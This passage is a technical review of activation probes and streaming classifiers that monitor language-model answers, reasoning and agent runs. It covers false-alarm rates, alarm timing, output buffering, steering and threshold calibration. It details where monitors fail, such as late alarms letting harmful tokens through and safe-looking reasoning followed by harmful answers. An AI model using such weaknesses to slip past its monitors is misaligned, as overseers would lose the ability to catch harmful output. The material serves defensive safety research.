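TRACE makes the same idea part of its formula, so its risk can never fall. It compares each activation with 800 recurring patterns that it has learned, and a recurrent network similar to Kelp's memory uses the activation and its nearest pattern to give token $i$ a risk $q_i$. The patterns add little accuracy. On WildGuard with Qwen3-8B, the detector's F1 was 0.837 with them and 0.844 without, and their main use is to let people inspect its decisions afterwards. The cumulative risk after $t$ tokens is

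$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

If $q_i$ is the chance that harm begins at token $i$ when none has begun before, then $1-q_i$ is the chance that it doesn't begin there. The product of these factors through token $t$ is the chance that no harm has begun by then, and $R_t$ is the chance that it has. TRACE can stop the answer when $R_t$ crosses a threshold, which is 0.5 in the main tests.

Small risks add up over a long answer. If every token has a risk of 0.0005, the cumulative risk is about 10% after 200 tokens and 63% after 2,000. An alarm set at 50% would go off at token 1,386, even though no token looked more suspicious than the rest. That alarm is reasonable if 0.0005 is the true risk, but if it's a small error the detector makes on ordinary text, any harmless answer that is long enough will set it off.

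Training partly corrects for this. For a harmless answer of $n$ tokens, the loss from the cumulative risk is, before weighting,

$$-\log(1-R_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(1-q_i) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

A constant risk of 0.0005 per token gives a harmless answer a loss of about 0.1 if it has 200 tokens and 1.0 if it has 2,000. Training therefore lowers the token risks more strongly on long harmless answers. A 2,000-token answer stays below the 0.5 threshold only if its average token risk is under about 0.00035.

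*TRACE* starts training with a token risk that doesn't depend on the answer's length. It sets this risk so that an answer of average length has a cumulative risk equal to the share of harmful answers in the training data, which is about 39% for Qwen3-8B's answers to S-Eval. At the start of training, an answer four times as long as the average would therefore have a cumulative risk of 86%, and the detector has to learn not to flag it if it's harmless. The threshold doesn't depend on length either. In a second set of tests, *TRACE* chose the threshold to keep false positives at or below 5% on validation answers, but still used one value for all lengths.

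The results suggest that the correction is incomplete. On S-Eval, most of TRACE's false alarms came from the longest fifth of harmless answers. If 5% of all harmless answers set off the alarm and more than half of those are in the longest fifth, the rate within that fifth is above 12.5%. Kelp's score can fall again, yet it had the same problem, so cumulative risk can't be the only cause. Like the rules that take a maximum, Kelp has more chances of a false alarm in a longer answer. Refusals also tend to be short, so the longest harmless answers may engage most closely with a dangerous request.

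TRACE was trained and tested only on answers of up to 2,048 tokens. In a 20,000-token answer, the average risk per token would have to stay below about 0.000035 to avoid an alarm, and whether TRACE can keep it that low is untested.

### How accurate and how early

TRACE and Kelp can be compared on the same answers because Li, Wu and colleagues published a benchmark in which each model answers the prompts itself. Kimi-K2 labeled the answers to the WildGuard prompts, after matching human labels 97% of the time in a trial. Kelp's trained detectors for these two data sets weren't available, so TRACE rebuilt Kelp from Kelp's paper. The table gives F1 when any token can trigger an alarm, and the last column gives Kelp's published results.

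| Model and prompts | TRACE | Kelp, rebuilt | Kelp, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.812 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.903 |

TRACE beats the rebuilt Kelp in five of the six cases, but it beats Kelp's original results in only four, two of them by tiny margins. Kelp's paper and its released code reportedly disagree on several details, which may explain part of the gap between the rebuilt and original results. TRACE has a clearer advantage on S-Eval than on WildGuard.

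Li, Wu and colleagues did not report where in an answer Kelp raised its alarms, so the positions below come from the rebuilt version. They are given as shares of the answer's length and cover only the harmful answers that the detector caught.

| Detector and test | Position of the alarm | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (7B), FineHarm | 18% (mean) | 97.2% | 2.3% |
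| Kelp, InternLM3 on WildGuard, threshold 0.5 | 10.8% (median) | 82.4% | 6.7% |
| TRACE, same answers and threshold | 17.0% (median) | 87.0% | 8.1% |
| Kelp, InternLM3 on S-Eval, stricter threshold | 13.7% (median) | 84.9% | 5% target |
| TRACE, same answers and target | 8.3% (median) | 89.1% | 5% target |

The Streaming Content Monitor caught half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. These figures aren't comparable with the others because they come from FineHarm, which has different prompts and answers.

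Neither Kelp nor TRACE consistently raises the alarm earlier. With both detectors' thresholds set for 5% false positives on WildGuard, Kelp's median alarm position for InternLM3 moved from 10.8% to 3.7% of the answer's length, while TRACE's moved from 17.0% to 27.9%. This test used a newly trained copy of Kelp, so alarm positions may vary considerably between training runs. In a 500-token answer streamed at 50 tokens a second, 3.7% is less than half a second of text and 27.9% is almost three seconds.

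These false positive rates are high for a system that interrupts users. At 5%, a service would cut off one harmless answer in twenty. Anthropic's complete system flagged only 0.05% of queries in real traffic, a hundred times less. But many of the prompts in these tests are deliberately dangerous, so the false positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversations.

Both activation detectors are fast. Kelp increased the time Qwen3-8B needed for 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, or about 0.42 milliseconds per token. TRACE takes 0.55 milliseconds per token on a different graphics processor. Kelp's overhead was 1.9% because the model was generating about 45 tokens a second. At 200 tokens a second, the same delay per token would add about 8%.

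### Why an alarm does not mark the start of harm

TRACE's risk may cross 0.5 at a different token from the one at which the answer became harmful, because training uses only the final risk, and the order of the factors doesn't change their product. Suppose a 400-token harmful answer has one token with a risk of 0.9 and almost no risk elsewhere. The final risk is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.105 whether that token is the 20th or the 380th, so training doesn't directly push the detector to put the high risk on the right token.

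The detector will often flag a token that predicts the label. If most training answers that begin with a disclaimer about hypothetical purposes are harmful, the detector can lower its loss by giving the disclaimer a high risk score. The alarm then comes before any harmful text and also stops harmless answers that begin the same way, as in Anthropic's example of two exchanges with a shared opening. Word labels don't fully prevent this. Li, Sheng and colleagues found that their monitor reacted to "However" in an answer that first condemned poaching and then gave instructions for it.

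*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows that a guard can reach the right final verdict on an answer but raise its alarm at the wrong time. Its test has 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but only one turns harmful, partway through. The basic version of the guard flagged the harmful answer and not the harmless one in only 13.9% of pairs. Its median first alarm on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a related version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer, when the guard had little to judge except the prompt.

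Training the guard to focus more on the answer improved the timing but made it less accurate at classifying whole answers. One such change raised the share of harmful turns it detected from 47.6% to 72.6%, while average F1 on ordinary benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 76.3. A developer choosing between these versions by F1 alone would pick the one with worse timing.

*SingProbe Technical Report* labels where harmful text begins in the answers of its test set, SingStreamBench, by adding one sentence at a time and judging all the text so far. A sentence can therefore be labeled harmful because of what came before it. Some cases pair a dangerous request with a safe refusal, to catch monitors that react to the request. Others put a long harmless introduction before the harmful text. The labels locate the start of the harmful text only to the nearest sentence.

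A scoring rule can also hide premature alarms. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests a streaming guard on 813 harmful answers in which annotators have marked the first harmful sentence. It counts an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence, because such sentences often open with neutral words. But since all 813 answers are harmful, a guard that flagged the first token of every answer would get a perfect score. The result therefore needs to be reported with a false positive rate on harmless answers.

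### Holding back the last few tokens

A service can compensate for a late alarm by showing the answer slightly behind the model. With a 16-token buffer, the reader receives each token only after the model has written 16 more. At 50 tokens a second, this postpones any harm by 0.32 seconds, giving the monitor that much more time to meet the timing condition. The reader waits only at the start, and then the text arrives at its usual speed. If the monitor raises an alarm, the service discards the tokens in the buffer.

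If the alarm comes at the $d$-th harmful token, the response takes another $r$ seconds, the model writes $v$ tokens a second and the buffer holds $B$ tokens, the number of harmful tokens that reach the reader is

$$\max(0,\; d + vr - B)$$

In the earlier example of smoothed scores, the slower moving average crossed a threshold of 3 at the 18th harmful token. With a 16-token buffer and an immediate stop, the reader would receive two harmful tokens. Raising the threshold to 3.9 delayed the alarm to the 39th harmful token, so the reader would receive 23.

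Adding a second check lets more harmful text past the buffer. If the probe raises its alarm after 30 harmful tokens, and a second classifier and the shutdown take another 1.1 seconds, the reader receives 69 harmful tokens. Hiding all of them would require an 85-token buffer and a delay of 1.7 seconds. The service could instead stop releasing text as soon as the probe raises its alarm and let the model keep writing while the second classifier runs. The reader would then receive 14 harmful tokens. A false alarm would cause only a pause, after which the waiting text could appear all at once.

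Short answers may not need streaming. The median answer in Microsoft's 2024 records of conversation traffic had 41 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second would finish in 0.82 seconds. At that speed, a service could hold back half of these answers until they were complete, delaying each by at most 0.82 seconds. Li, Wu and colleagues implicitly assume that answers are held back in a similar way when they report Kelp's most impressive safety result, a drop in the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. They calculated this by replacing each flagged answer with a refusal, but a reader of a live stream would already have received everything before the alarm.

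Checking less often also uses up some of the buffer. *SentGuard* (2026) runs alongside the model with a small buffer and judges the text at the end of each sentence, because decisions about single tokens can be unstable. To hold back the start of a 30-token sentence until the check, the buffer would need to be at least 30 tokens, or 0.6 seconds. *PGuard* (2026), an activation monitor for models that handle images as well as text, can save computation by reporting a score only once every few tokens. If it reported every eighth token, an alarm could come up to seven tokens late. The study's analysis of early stopping uses a score at every token, so it doesn't include this delay.

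TRACE can also change the answer without stopping it. When an activation matches a pattern associated with harm, TRACE moves it towards a harmless pattern before the model writes the next token. These edits start at the second token of the answer, without waiting for the cumulative risk to cross a threshold. Among WildGuard prompts that had originally drawn harmful answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of new answers judged harmful fell from 87.3% to 30.6%. Refusals on the other prompts rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. But TRACE edited at least one activation in three quarters of the answers to those other prompts, and the researchers caution that some of the apparent safety gain may come from less fluent or more repetitive text.

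## Predicting a harmful or false answer before it is written

A service that stops an answer once harmful text begins needs a buffer to keep the first harmful tokens from the reader. The service could act sooner if the model's activations indicated what the answer would contain. Three studies from 2026 look for such a signal at different points: a few tokens before harmful text, during the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and just before the first token of the answer.

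A score computed before the model has written anything harmful is a forecast, because the same request can end in a refusal or in a set of instructions. An early monitor may therefore block many answers that would have been harmless, so an earlier alarm is not always better.

### Up to sixteen tokens of warning

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harm that is not evident from any single word, such as a polite reply that drifts towards encouraging self-harm. The monitor reads activations from the eighth-to-last layer of the model writing the answer, reduces each activation to 128 numbers, and computes three linear scores from those numbers.

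The first is a hazard score, $f_t$. Its training data come from FineHarm. If harm begins at token $o$, the training label at token $t$ is 1 when

$$0 \le o - t \le 16$$

and 0 otherwise. By this formula the label returns to 0 once the harmful text is under way, so the score learns to recognise the approach of harm. The second is a support score, $c_t$, which is high for safe, supportive or calming text and counts against an alarm. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the activation has drifted from a summary of the prompt's activations. Its training uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and the unsafe answer has to score higher. The monitor combines the three,

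$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

smooths the result with an EMA of weight 0.3, and raises an alarm above a threshold.

A 16-token buffer would give the monitor just as much time without any prediction, so even a perfect hazard score would have only the small advantage of sparing the reader a wait at the start.

The table compares AUROC on two sets of subtly harmful text. DiaSafety contains conversational replies whose safety depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains personal advice. The last two rows give results for language models that read text.

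| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 | 0.678 |

AERIC scores higher, although its error ranges overlap with those of Qwen3Guard-Stream. But these figures use the score at the end of a complete answer, so they measure detection rather than prediction. The hazard score is the only one trained to anticipate harm. On Harmful Advice with Qwen3-8B, it reached only 0.687 by itself and 0.843 when combined with the support score.

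A second test measured how early the alarm came when models answered 904 harmful requests under an instruction not to refuse. With Qwen3-8B, AERIC raised an alarm within eight tokens on 57.5% of the requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and within 64 tokens on 64.4%. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised one within 64 tokens on 10.6%. Across two models and two sets of requests, stopping the answer at AERIC's alarm kept an average of 24 to 42 tokens from the reader.

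With Qwen3-8B, about nine in ten of the alarms in the first 64 tokens came in the first eight. Eight tokens are barely enough to restate the request, so AERIC was probably reacting mostly to the prompt, and a check before the answer could have done that sooner. The test can't confirm this because it included no harmless requests and nobody marked whether or where each answer became harmful. Without those marks, the amount of warning before the first harmful token is also unknown. The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is uneven too. AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in its calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its standard setting. Qwen3Guard-Stream also judges only the text so far, so it is right not to flag a harmless opening.

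The evidence on speed is clearer. On 63 harmful prompts with Qwen3-8B, AERIC increased mean latency by 2.34%, or about 27 milliseconds for an answer of up to 64 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream increased it by 79.40%. Both measurements add the guard's running time to the generator's, so a guard that runs alongside the generator, as the Streaming Content Monitor does, would delay the reader less.

### Tracking a score through the model's reasoning

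Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If the service hides this text, a monitor has several seconds to work before the user receives anything. A monitor that only reads the reasoning can be misled. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and data set, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

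They therefore trained a probe on activations and computed its score after every token of the prompt and the reasoning. The resulting sequence of scores is a *probe trajectory*. A small neural network $\phi$ turns each token's activation $h_i$ into a vector of 256 numbers. For each of those numbers, the probe keeps the largest value so far, the *cumulative maximum*, and then applies a linear formula:

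$$u_t = \max_{i \le t}\, \phi(h_i), \qquad s_t = w \cdot u_t + b$$

It does this for 12 to 14 layers and combines their scores.

The score can fall even though no number in $u_t$ can, because some of the weights in $w$ are negative. Suppose the vector has two numbers, with weights +1 and −1. A dangerous request raises the first number to 5, so the score is 5. If the model then plans a refusal and the second number rises to 8, the score drops to −3. Google's MultiMax takes the maximum of the scores themselves, so its overall score can never fall. A reasoning model may discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it, so a monitor that can't lower its score would raise many false alarms. In long traces, the cumulative maximum can miss new evidence, because a number changes only when a new value exceeds all the earlier ones.

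Pooling across tokens predicted harmful answers much better than using the last token alone. Averaged over models and types of training data, AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone. The last-token probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether the shape of the trajectory adds any information beyond its final score. They computed 55 features, such as the slope, the largest fall from a peak, and the ratio of the last value to the highest. They then trained a second classifier on these features and compared it with the final score in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

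| AUROC of the final score | Combinations | Average change from using the shape | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | +0.217 | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | +0.068 | 27 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 28 |

The shape helps when the probe works badly on new data, but some of the largest gains come from probes that ranked the answers backwards. Gemma-4-12B's probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on the Aegis data set, and the shape raised it to 0.802. Reversing the sign of the final score alone would have given 0.693. The second classifier was also trained on labels of what each model did, while the probe was trained on ready-made template examples, so better labels may explain part of the improvement. A developer whose probe already works well has little reason to add the second classifier. In the bottom row of the table, it made results significantly worse in 14 combinations.

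The shape also does not solve the problem of misleading reasoning. At a false positive rate of 5%, the final score caught 38.4% of the 508 harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, and the shape caught 42.1%. The difference could be chance, and both methods missed most of these answers.

#### How much reasoning the forecast needs

After 5% of the reasoning, or about 30 tokens of the median 592-token trace, the average AUROC for harmful answers was already 0.906. It rose to 0.944 by the end. The trajectory includes the prompt, and the comparison has no result for the prompt alone, so those 30 tokens may have contributed very little.

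When the researchers measured progress as a share of the reasoning, wrong answers to mathematics problems were even easier to predict early, with an AUROC of 0.857 at 5% of the reasoning and 0.842 at the end. When they gave every trace the same number of tokens, the AUROC instead rose from 0.777 after 50 tokens to 0.831 after 4,000. Mathematics traces vary so much in length that 5% was 21 tokens for a trace at the lower quartile and 129 at the upper. If difficult problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, the number of tokens in the first 5% helps predict whether the answer is wrong. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the features, but others, such as the number of peaks, can still reflect it. The results for fixed numbers of tokens are the better guide for a running monitor, because the length of the reasoning isn't known until it ends.

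An early alarm may not help much here. At 50 tokens a second, 592 tokens of reasoning take about 12 seconds, and an alarm on the last token still comes before the answer begins. An alarm after 5% of the reasoning would save about 11 seconds of computation, but it would lower AUROC by almost 0.04. If the reasoning is hidden, the earlier alarm also wouldn't protect the user any better.

### Before the first token of the answer

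The earliest useful time to monitor activations is at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the question but written nothing. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) call this position zero and test whether activations there predict a *hallucination*, a fluent but false answer. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes at position zero and at the first four tokens of the answer. They compared the probes with the model's output confidence, which combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, adjusted for length. The table gives AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

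| Model | Probe at position zero | Best probe at any of the five positions | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

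Output confidence beat the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Its lead over the probe at position zero ranged from 0.07 to 0.16.

Roy and colleagues report that the signal peaks at position zero in some of the larger models, but their test compared position zero only with position four. After correction for testing seven models, the difference stayed significant only in Pythia-1.4B. The best probe also beat the one at position zero in every model, though a different choice of layer may explain part of that.

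They conclude that probes are still useful because confidence is available only once the model has started to answer. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a service could hold back a short trivia answer until it was complete and then use confidence, the more accurate measure. The model also computes its probabilities for the first token from the same state that the probe reads at position zero, so a rough measure of confidence, which the study did not test, is available at the same moment.

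*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a larger benefit from waiting. Its probe for errors scored 54.4% at the end of the prompt and 71.6% at the last token of the response, which suggests that most of the signal develops while the model writes.

### Prompts that can lead to either outcome

Better training can't remove all the false alarms from an early monitor. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer 30% of the time. As with Anthropic's two exchanges that share an opening, the probe gives the same score every time. If that score is above the threshold, 70 of every 100 refusals are unnecessary, and if it is below, the monitor misses all 30 harmful answers. Even the most accurate possible probe would only put the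 probability at 0.3, which doesn't separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

Outcomes become separable in the activations only after the model's choices start to differ. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), reasoning models are often uncertain at first and settle on a course of action during the chain of thought. Activations partway through carry information about how likely each outcome is.

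Whether a prompt leads to a harmful answer also depends on the model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The researchers then trained five text classifiers to predict harmful answers. When four of the classifiers saw only the prompt, 51% to 54% of the cases they flagged had safe answers. The fifth, which relied heavily on the response, did far worse without it.

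Waiting for the answer improved detection. One of the four, a version of WildGuard, caught 59% of harmful answers from the prompt alone and 76% with the full response, while its false positive rate stayed at about 2%. After 30% of the response, the five classifiers had reached roughly 85% to 95% of their final accuracy, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. In a 300-token answer, however, 30% is 90 tokens, which may already include something dangerous. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stopped answers, so they didn't measure how much harmful text would get through.

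An activation probe should be better than these classifiers at telling models apart, because it reads the model that is about to answer. But it can still confuse a dangerous request with a dangerous answer. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) forecasts harmful answers from activations just after the first generated token. Its detector had the best F1 in nine of ten tests against other early detectors and text classifiers, but one recurring error was flagging sensitive prompts that received safe or evasive answers. The detector was also less accurate at position zero, which Wang, Wei and colleagues take as evidence that the first token adds information. That is plausible, but they trained the detector on the later position, so the mismatch alone could have lowered its accuracy.

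How early a monitor should act therefore depends on what its alarm triggers. A 30% chance of harm is a good reason to watch an answer more closely or hold back its first sentences, but a poor reason to refuse.

### Detecting a problem without correcting it

An early alarm would be more valuable if the service could use it to fix the answer. One method is *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Roy and colleagues took the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones and added it at position zero, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models.

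One explanation is that a probe can detect a sign of error without detecting its cause. If the probe has learned to recognise obscure questions, moving the activation towards "familiar question" won't supply a fact the model never learned. GPT-2 Small probably lacked many of the facts, since it answered only 13.2% of the questions correctly.

Still, zero corrections is surprising, because almost any disturbance that changes hundreds of wrong answers should make a few of them right by chance. The study doesn't report how often steering changed an answer at all, so the intervention may have been too weak. It also covered only one position at a time and two choices of layer. The result is good evidence that being able to detect false answers doesn't automatically make it possible to correct them, but weak evidence that no steering method can. The medical study also failed to correct errors with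 fixed linear steering, even though a probe could detect them. One possible reason, given in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, is that the features that encode a model's future behaviour differ from those that researchers usually steer.

Harmful answers may be easier to correct than false ones, because a model trained for safety can already refuse. TRACE's edits greatly reduced harmful answers on one set of prompts. Wang and colleagues' single edit after the first token had a smaller effect, cutting the share of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%. An edit in a random direction cut it to 74.4%, so the learned direction accounts for only about half of the improvement.

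The researchers had more success with resampling, in which the service discards a risky first token and draws another. In 25 cases where Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful answer, the detector found a low-risk alternative token for 21, and 17 of the new answers were safe. But they did not compare this with replacing the first token at random, which would also have made some of these answers safe. They call the experiment a preliminary check.

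If a service could tell from early activations which correction would work, it could choose between steering, resampling and refusing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) predicts from the first few tokens whether a steering attempt will succeed, with an average F1 of about 0.7 on concepts absent from the training data. That could save the computation needed to complete a failed attempt, but it would still misjudge many attempts.

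*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies resampling to multi-step reasoning. When a probe detects a likely error in a step, the system writes several alternatives and keeps the one whose activations get the lowest error score from the probe. It intervenes at most three times per problem to limit the extra computation. Choosing the lowest score also favours incorrect steps that the probe fails to detect, and the system is more likely to produce one when it tries more alternatives. A developer who uses a probe this way therefore needs a separate check on the final answer.

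## Stopping agent runs early at repeated checkpoints

An agent works in rounds of an action followed by the environment's response, so a monitor can make a new forecast after every round, with more evidence each time. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used activation probes this way to stop runs that were likely to fail.

A run counts as a failure here if the agent gets its task wrong, for example by buying the wrong product in a simulated shop. Stopping such runs early is meant to save computation. Since failure doesn't mean causing harm, the results are no evidence that a probe can recognise a harmful run.

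The statistics of false alarms do carry over to safety monitors. Stopping a successful run by mistake corresponds to stopping a harmless one, and every check adds another chance of that mistake. If 90% of successful runs pass every check, the monitor has the equivalent of a 10% false positive rate per run. The consequences of stopping late are different, because stopping a failing run after round six still saves the tokens of every later round, but stopping a harmful run then would not undo a harmful action in round two.

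### A probe for each of the first six rounds

Ruan and colleagues tested agents built on three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B) in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has up to 20 rounds to combine ingredients into a target item. In WebShop, it has up to 10 rounds to search a simulated shop and buy an item that matches a request. Each model had 800 runs in each environment, with 100 TextCraft tasks attempted eight times each and 200 WebShop tasks attempted four times each.

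The monitor has a *gate* at the end of each of the first six rounds. At each gate, a linear probe reads one layer's activation at the last token of the agent's action and gives a failure score. If the score is above that round's threshold, the run stops. The monitor doesn't average scores over tokens or rounds. Each round has its own probe, which the researchers trained only on runs that were still going at that point.

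In TextCraft, the probes predicted failure after the first round with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B's probe started at 0.591 but reached 0.896 by round three and more than 0.92 later. Llama-3.2-3B's WebShop probe was close to chance for the first two rounds. That agent needed stricter formatting instructions to reduce its invalid actions, and the experiment can't separate trouble with the format from trouble with the task.

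Ruan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the agent's visible behaviour, including the length of the run so far, the probabilities of the tokens it wrote and the number of error messages it had received. This classifier was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around rounds three and four, when more than a third of runs had finished. When both methods used the same gating system and aimed to keep 95% of successful runs, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 9.9% for the behavioural classifier. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%.

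### How errors add up across gates

A successful run has to pass every gate. Suppose two gates each pass 98% of successful runs. If both would stop the same 2%, then 98% survive. If they would stop different runs, the losses add up to 4% and only 96% survive. More generally, if gate $r$ on its own would pass a share $p_r$ of successful runs, the share $R$ that survives all the gates lies in the range

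$$1-\sum_r (1-p_r) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min_r p_r$$

With six gates at 98%, that range is 88% to 98%. Independent errors would give 88.6%. False alarms accumulate over many token positions in the same way, but six checks are few enough to measure the combined effect directly.

A developer who wants to keep 90% of successful runs through six gates could plan for the worst case by having each gate pass about 98.3% of them. This is safe but lets more failing runs continue than necessary, because a run that looks bad in round two often still looks bad in round three, so the gates' mistakes overlap. Making every gate equally strict is also wasteful. An early gate can save more tokens but may have a weak signal, while a late gate has fewer tokens left to save and puts fewer successful runs at risk, since some have already finished.

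### Deciding how much error each gate may make

Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds in two stages. The first stage uses the successful runs from 20% of the tasks. Given a required pass rate at one gate, the software finds the lowest threshold for which the true pass rate meets that requirement with 95% confidence. It uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For example, if a threshold passes 98 of 100 successful runs, the lower bound on the true pass rate is about 93.8%, which meets a requirement of 90% but not one of 95%.

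The second stage chooses the six requirements. Each can be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% switches the gate off, so there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ combinations. The software simulates all of them on another 20% of the tasks and records how many successful runs pass every gate and how many tokens the gates save. Counting the runs that pass the whole sequence accounts for any overlap between the gates' mistakes. The software then picks the combination that saves the most tokens while beating the retention target by at least two percentage points. The remaining 60% of the tasks are for testing.

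The procedure includes the two-point margin because the best of 46,656 combinations was probably lucky on the data used to choose it. In a separate test on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random splits of the tasks. Up to 12 of the 20 monitors fell below their target without the margin, depending on the target, compared with at most four when the margin was used. A developer who runs the procedure once could therefore still get a monitor that falls below its target.

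There is a simpler way to control the error over a whole run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, point out that a run sets off a false alarm at some step exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. They record the highest score of each successful calibration run and set one threshold that few of those maxima exceed. The resulting limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has. To make scores from different steps comparable, they convert the scores so far into a ratio:

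$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{success})}$$

A run has $M_t = 3$ if its scores up to step $t$ are three times as common among failures as among successes. In their experiments, the scores came from models that rate an agent's steps, but the method can use scores from any source, including a probe. Ruan and colleagues did not compare the method with their search over six gates.

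### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

The search aims at a retention target but doesn't guarantee it. For a guarantee, the developer has to freeze the chosen gates and test them once on new successful runs. Even a perfect result proves only so much. If the true retention is $p$, the chance that all $n$ runs survive is $p^n$. The test can't rule out a value of $p$ at 95% confidence while that chance is above 5%, so the highest retention it can certify is

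$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 114 successful runs, this is about 97.4%. Certifying 98% takes 149 successful runs and certifying 99% takes 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. A better probe doesn't lower these numbers, which assume that the monitor stops no successful runs in the test. If it stops one, a 99% guarantee needs at least 473.

Collecting enough successful runs can take many attempts. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that Ruan and colleagues used as a harder test, the Qwen3-1.7B agent succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts. At that rate, 299 successes would take about 1,350 attempts. A safety monitor would need harmless runs instead, which are usually plentiful, but it would also need a stricter limit on false alarms. Certifying that it stops no more than 0.05% of harmless runs, the share of queries that Anthropic's complete system flagged, would take at least 5,990 harmless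 runs without a false alarm.

The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble those in the test. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a threshold can transfer badly to new runs. Its monitor is a group of small language models that read the text of an agent's last three steps, starting at step five and then at every third step. They set one threshold using the highest scores of 90 successful coding runs, aiming to stop at most 5% of successes. On new runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 1.0% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, more than five times the limit. An activation probe could have the same problem. Ruan and colleagues recalibrated their monitor for each environment and didn't test whether the thresholds transfer.

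### What the gates saved

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks. The first three result columns use a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and the last uses 95%. These monitors combined the probe with the behavioural features, though the probe alone did about as well.

| Environment and model | Six searched gates, 90% | Best single gate, 90% | Equal allocation, 90% | Six searched gates, 95% |
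|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 5.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 13.6% |

The searched gates beat the best single gate in every combination. Their relative advantage was largest for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, where the signal was weak in the first two rounds. Average retention stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every combination.

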